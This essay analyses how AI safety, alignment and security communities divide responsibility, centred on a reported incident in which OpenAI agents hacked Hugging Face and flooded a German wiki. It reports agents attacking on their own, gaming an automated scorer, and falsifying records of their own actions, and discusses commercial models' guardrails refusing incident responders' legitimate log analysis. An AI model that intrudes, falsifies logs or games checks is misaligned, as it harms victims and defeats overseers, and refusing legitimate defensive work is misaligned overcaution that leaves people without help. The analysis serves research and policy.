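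(Whether the agents count as adversaries is a separate problem. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, in a comment quoted by Common Dreams, said that "The AI itself was the attacker", which is the case that definitions based on intent handle worst.)

### A middle position

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 14 September 2026) is the most developed attempt to reconcile the two sides. Kapoor and Narayanan, who have long argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, concede something to each community.

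They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that incidents like this are "primarily a security story", but they disagree that the answer is simply to apply 30-year-old methods. In their view, keeping capable agents within limits, which they call AI control, is an unsolved research problem. Known methods would have prevented this intrusion but may not be enough for later models.

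They agree with the safety community that technical and political action is urgently needed. But they reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and want companies to defend against specific risks such as hacking and biological weapons. They also think an additional dollar would do more good in control than in alignment, since companies are not yet using existing control techniques. They would spend it on research, on turning that research into usable tools, and on changing organisations so that people use the tools.

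The argument about the additional dollar is persuasive for the summer of 2026. It should weaken as companies adopt the neglected techniques, and OpenAI said in August that it was adopting many of them. The comparison would then be between new research on control and on alignment, and the July intrusion provides much less evidence about which is the better investment.

A different problem with preferring specific risks is that someone has to list them. A careful planner in 2025 would have listed hacking, but I doubt many would have listed agents filling up an old German wiki.

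Mowshowitz had given the safety side's main answer in July, writing that if models keep improving, "better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough". Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, given the right investment. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people will still be able to see what agents are doing.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether agents have successfully tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in such tampering, and about 7 percent of transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

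Both found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and found little or no sign that they were trying to fool people. The agents also wrote openly about their plans, so monitoring their reasoning looks very promising in hindsight. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that agents' misbehavior has become visible while they are still bad at hiding it. If later models learn to reason covertly, as many alignment researchers expect, that advantage will disappear and the case for fixing the training will be much stronger.

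Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to what could go wrong before a model's release.

### At work, in public and in court

Abbott's three arenas give three different pictures of the dispute.

In practice, the boundary is already hard to find. OpenAI's August post lists monitoring of models' reasoning under "Security and monitoring", while the technical report describes it as monitoring "for alignment issues". Under the new procedure, serious alerts go to both researchers and security engineers. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The procedure is a plan, and it still depends on the judgement of whoever answers the alert, as the response in June did. But it gives the two groups a shared task and a deadline, which is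 more than most of the frameworks do.

The groups look further apart in public. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, described them in TIME in October as two communities clashing over how to control AI and "who gets to decide whether it's safe". This is a dispute about jurisdiction, in nearly the same terms Abbott uses. Kapoor and Narayanan had likewise called the polarisation between the two communities counterproductive. The public argument may exaggerate the division, since people who think the intrusion was partly a security failure and partly an alignment failure have less reason to post about it.

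California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Evidence about alignment could matter as much as evidence about security to whether the attack was foreseeable, even though the phrase "inadequate safeguards" suggests a security failure. OpenAI's technical report calls reward hacking a long-standing problem that the company has studied extensively, which could help the state show that the attack was foreseeable. But the report also attributes the intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which could help OpenAI's defense. A court could find the company liable without deciding whether the intrusion was a security failure or an alignment failure.

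Criminal law would be a worse fit. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence requires "that you knowingly hack a website". OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know. Some of the agents wrote that they did, but agents can't be prosecuted.

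## What gets lost between the groups?

The best-documented loss is that precautions against one threat can obstruct people dealing with another. This happened to Hugging Face's staff when they investigated the July 2026 break-in. The evidence is weaker for other losses that people blame on the divisions between safety, alignment and security.

In the table, "documented" means somebody has recorded the loss happening, "plausible" means there is indirect evidence for it, and "only asserted" means there is no good evidence for it yet.

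| Claimed loss | Grade |
|---|---|
| Guardrails stopped responders from analysing an attack | Documented |
| The refusals seriously weakened the defence | Only asserted |
| Misaligned behaviour had no clear reporting route | Documented, in one case |
| Protecting laboratories displaces work on weaknesses in models | Plausible |
| People use the same words in different senses | Documented |
| The groups repeat one another's work | Only asserted |

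### When guardrails block the defenders

After the break-in, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which they could run on their own computers.

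Two reasonable policies conflicted. AI developers block requests that look like help with a cyberattack, because they usually can't tell who is asking or why. Incident responders examine everything an intruder leaves behind, including working attack code, because any part they skip may show which passwords the intruder has.

A better filter would not fully solve this, because defenders and criminals may paste in the same code. When they do, the developer can't distinguish them by the text and has to find out who they are. If a hypothetical 1,000 requests contained live attack code, 950 from defenders and 50 from criminals, refusing them all would stop the criminals but also obstruct the defenders.

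The developers' answer is to verify defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme that makes it easier for verified defenders to use the company's models for security work, though they still may not use them to steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* shows that the programme had grown beyond a pilot by April 2026, three months before the break-in. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI founder Greg Brockman says the aim is to give defenders a head start over attackers. He adds that other companies have since released open-weight models with hacking abilities, which presumably shortens that head start.

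OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the incident and urged other defenders to apply. But if the models that refused were Anthropic's, joining OpenAI's programme would not have unblocked them. Anthropic runs its own programme. PromptArmor, a security vendor, questions in *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* whether either programme solves the problem, because reduced guardrails often apply to only some of a provider's models.

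Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, went further and argued that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). Her claim is too strong if it includes programmes a company can join beforehand, but it seems right for a company that hasn't joined one and suddenly needs access.

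Politics made the collision more likely. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that in June the US government blocked distribution of two Anthropic models after reports of a jailbreak, and asked OpenAI to restrict a model until the company could show that its guardrails against hacking were robust. Developers therefore had a strong reason to refuse too much rather than too little. A month later David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited the Hugging Face case as proof that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle".

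Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from the case. The guardrails obstructed a defender, but one incident can't show how many attackers they stop elsewhere. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter, telling Forlini that the proprietary models were dangerous to rely on during an attack. Delangue's business is built around open models, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion as well as direct experience of the problem.

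The refusals probably did Hugging Face little harm. Even with the fallback model, its staff did in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems. A small firm without the hardware or expertise to run a large model could be harmed much more, but nobody seems to have documented such a case.

It is also unclear how much of this loss comes from the division between groups. A single team of safety and security staff would still have faced identical requests from attackers and defenders. Involving more security staff might have led to an emergency route for responders, because they know that victims rarely apply before an attack.

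### Problems without an owner

A problem can also get lost between the groups when neither group's procedures cover it. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with posts is the clearest case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company followed a traditional security playbook for the Hugging Face incident but treated the wiki as an instance of misalignment. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not fit cleanly into either category because nobody had clearly broken in and nobody was hurt.

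OpenAI has since filled part of this gap. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change or drop it, and other developers don't have to copy it.

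The warning signs that OpenAI's staff failed to pass on before the break-in are a weaker example. OpenAI has not said whether the team that first noticed them worked on alignment, security or something else, so the case doesn't show that information was lost between those fields.

In June 2026, a specialist in attacks on machine learning models made a broader complaint about ownership, arguing that "AI security" is coming to mean protecting frontier laboratories, especially from Chinese theft, while the weaknesses of the models themselves are becoming a side issue. Those weaknesses include planted instructions, poisoned training data and models that reveal private information from their training. A laboratory that is well protected against theft can still sell a hospital a chatbot that leaks patients' records. The hospital can't fix this by installing a patch, as it would for ordinary software.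 The developer may have to retrain the model, or the hospital may have to accept the risk.

The specialist runs a company that does this supposedly neglected kind of work, so the complaint needs other evidence. A research agenda published the next month allows a rough check. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to rank what the field should do. About half of the ten projects rated most important mainly protect AI companies and their assets:

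- a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI
- sharing threat intelligence with the laboratories
- secure hardware that protects a model while it runs
- public investment in the laboratories' security
- a tamper-proof module for storing model weights

None of the ten is specifically about planted instructions or poisoned data. That fits the complaint, but several would limit the damage from a manipulated model, for instance by giving finer control over what an agent may do. The agenda also concentrates on the most capable models, which only a few companies build, so it was likely to focus on those companies from the start. Outside the agenda, security engineers are still working on models' weaknesses. In October, for example, the ISO and IEC security committee published a standard on threats to AI systems. Showing displacement would require figures on how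 money and staff have moved between the two kinds of work.

### Confused words and repeated work

Gekker and colleagues come from RAND, a research organisation, the AI security company Irregular and several other bodies. They ranked the projects as follows:

1. They interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
2. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society added ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5.
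3. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4.
4. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched for existing work on it.
5. They combined the results in a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" represents the new project. If three groups are already working on something, a fourth gets credit for only a quarter of the value.

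A shared taxonomy (an agreed set of terms) ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance, scoring 15.2 against 46.9 for the national deterrence strategy. So the experts apparently thought confused language was cheap to fix but far from the field's biggest problem.

Even the ninth place is fragile. The published average and spread fit a panel of ten in which one person rated the taxonomy 5, five rated it 4, two rated it 3 and two rated it 2:

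(1 × 100 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 15.2

On that reading, one enthusiastic panelist accounted for about two-thirds of the score. Without that person, the average would be 5.8 and the taxonomy would drop off the cost-effectiveness list. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their panels were small and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

Their examples of confused terms are more convincing than the ranking.

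| Term | One sense | Another sense |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protecting AI systems from cyber threats | What advanced AI means for national security |
| Alignment | Fitting what a particular user wants | Fitting the values of society |
| Control | The general problem of steering AI systems | A specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence |
| Trustworthiness | Robustness or transparency | A wide range of concerns from AI ethics |

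They give these as illustrations and propose a proper survey of who uses which sense. Still, documents from all the groups show the same variation, so the confusion is well documented. The damage it does is less certain. Gekker and colleagues say that people without a common language risk working in isolation and missing chances to collaborate, but they don't describe a project that failed for this reason.

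They also warn against standardising terms too early, since some differences reflect real disagreements. A glossary could stop an official from confusing national security with computer security, but even with one, Khlaaf and many alignment researchers would disagree about whether a system that does what its developer intends is safe.

The claim that these groups repeat each other's work has the weakest support. Security organisations have published several overlapping lists of threats to AI, but those lists come mostly from one profession and serve different readers. Better evidence would be a case where two groups spent months on the same problem because neither knew about the other. Such cases may well exist, and some might be useful, because a result is more credible when a second team reaches it independently.

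The agenda discloses at length its writers' interests in some of its conclusions. Irregular sells red teaming and audits, both of which are among the recommended priorities. RAND gave its outside reviewers the disclosure and asked them to look for bias. These interests matter less for the taxonomy, because it would be hard to sell.

### The case for separate fields

The simplest argument for keeping the fields apart is that their methods take years to learn. A security engineer who knows how intruders move through a cloud network can't easily judge whether a training method has made a model deceptive, and an alignment researcher can't easily certify an emergency brake. Someone who had to learn all three fields might be mediocre at each.

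Separate fields can also criticise one another. When outsiders reviewed DeepMind's safety case on scheming, they noticed that it lacked a definition of "severe harm", which people trained in safety cases look for early. Khlaaf, who has raised objections to alignment, also learned what "safety" meant in another industry. If everyone had the same training and went to the same conferences, fewer people would be able to spot such problems, and fewer would be willing to criticise colleagues who might review their next grant application.

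The third argument is that people in a single field would share the same mistakes. Around 2015, most academics regarded the loss of control over AI as a fringe worry, but a separate community kept working on it. In 2020, effective altruists did not generally treat AI security as a priority, but researchers studying hostile inputs kept working on it. A unified field run by either majority might have dropped one of the two subjects.

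The value of separation depends on how often the groups make the same mistakes. Suppose two groups each examine a new model, and each has a probability *p* of missing a dangerous flaw. If *r* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same flaws), then:

chance that both miss it = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If each group misses 20 percent of flaws (an invented figure), the chance that both miss the same flaw is 4 percent when *r* is 0, 12 percent when it is 0.5 and 20 percent when it is 1. Suppose that merging the groups produces a better-informed team that misses only 10 percent of flaws. That team does better than two groups that often miss the same flaws, but worse than two whose misses are independent. So someone who wants a merger has to show that the combined team would catch more flaws than the two groups catch between them, not just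 more than either catches alone.

Independent criticism also requires both groups to examine the same model and someone to act on both reports. Safety and ethics researchers seldom discuss one another's work. Nobody has measured whether safety and security researchers ignore each other to the same extent, but if they do, the benefit of independent criticism is mostly hypothetical. The case for separate fields is a strong argument against merging them completely, but it does little to justify a lack of communication between them.

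### What would show that merging helps?

A company or an institute could test the question fairly directly by building a copy of a realistic AI agent system and planting, say, 50 flaws in it, such as passwords that an intruder could find, training that rewards cheating, and alerts that nobody reads. Some reviewers would work as one mixed team, and others as separate security, alignment and system safety teams that pool their reports at the end. Both arrangements would have the same number of people and hours. The organisers could then count how many flaws each arrangement found and see which ones both missed.

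The important comparison is between a mixed team and separate teams that pool their reports. A mixed team would probably beat a team of only security engineers, but that would show the value of varied training, not of merging.

Real incidents could also provide evidence. OpenAI now sends serious alerts to both researchers and security engineers. If it published the time from first warning to shutdown before and after this change, outsiders could see whether joint handling was faster, though other safeguards changed in the same months and could also explain a difference. To study the refusals, developers could stage an attack and measure how long a victim takes to get verified access. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing whether reading a proposed set of definitions helps people understand the terms better.

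Such results are hard to find. Until they exist, the evidence better supports connecting the groups at particular points than merging them.

### Attempts to join the groups

Groups can work together without first agreeing on what they are doing. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer made this point in 1989 with the idea of a boundary object, something several groups use but each understands in its own way. They studied the early twentieth-century history of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. A trapper could see a dead animal as something to sell, while the museum's director saw evidence of how species respond to their environment. They could cooperate because the trapper delivered the animal with a form recording where and when he had caught it.

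An AI agent's log could work in the same way. A security engineer reads it to find out which passwords to change, an alignment researcher reads it for signs of what the agent was pursuing, and a system safety engineer looks for the moment when someone could have stopped it. They need to agree on the format and on who may see it, which is a much smaller task than agreeing on what "safety" means. (Safety cases can play this role as well, though so far they have also given the groups something specific to argue about.)

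**Translators** explain one group's problems in another's terms. Rescorla's guide for policymakers, for example, covers both deliberate attacks and misbehaviour with no attacker. Some security courses do something similar. Employers buy one of them as compliance and risk training, but it also covers the paperclip thought experiment, and its organiser reports that sceptical security staff finish it alarmed about AI safety. This is encouraging, but the organiser sells the course and admits to possible bias.

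People who translate between these communities can also redraw the boundaries between them. Harriet Farlow, who founded the AI security company Mileva Security Labs, gave a conference talk entitled "Cyber security is a subset of AI security", according to Black Hat MEA's *Harriet Farlow*. Many security engineers would say that AI security is a subset of cyber security. The title may just be meant to attract an audience, but it also treats the larger and older profession as a branch of the newer one.

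Efforts to translate between the groups have produced guides, courses and talks, but not yet enough people who can do both security and AI safety work. The careers site 80,000 Hours says that AI safety is short of people with the necessary security experience, and it recommends the work partly for that reason.

Joint conferences have at least brought the groups together. At the *Paris AI Security Forum 2025*, one speaker warned that AI systems seeking power could escape human control, while Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs (now Irregular) described how hostile states were probing AI for weaknesses. AI Security Forum's *Vegas Forum Schedule* records a sister event in Las Vegas that August. Nevo and Lahav later helped write the 2026 agenda, but the forum deserves little credit for their collaboration because they were already giving talks together.

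The agenda is probably the most substantial attempt so far. Its authors include Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned AI, and people from RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. They define AI security broadly enough to include containing potentially malicious agents. One of their projects is to work out how an AI agent could attack the computers it runs on if someone directed it to, and they note that nearly all of this work would also help if the agent attacked on its own. Security engineers and alignment researchers could both use the result without agreeing on which case is more worrying.

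Another project changed its name. The workshop listed it as "AI Control", with the aim of provably preventing "unaligned AI" from taking specific actions, such as copying itself out of the company. In the published agenda it became the formal verification of security properties. Both descriptions fit the project, but the new one is more likely to attract security engineers.

The agenda's claim to represent the whole field is weaker. The fourteen people at the workshop had backgrounds in cybersecurity and AI, in AI policy and national security, or in both. Alignment and system safety engineering had no separate category, so at least one of the three groups may have had no one there. So far the agenda has produced a list that people from two of the groups were willing to sign, but it is hard to find evidence that anyone has started a project because of it.
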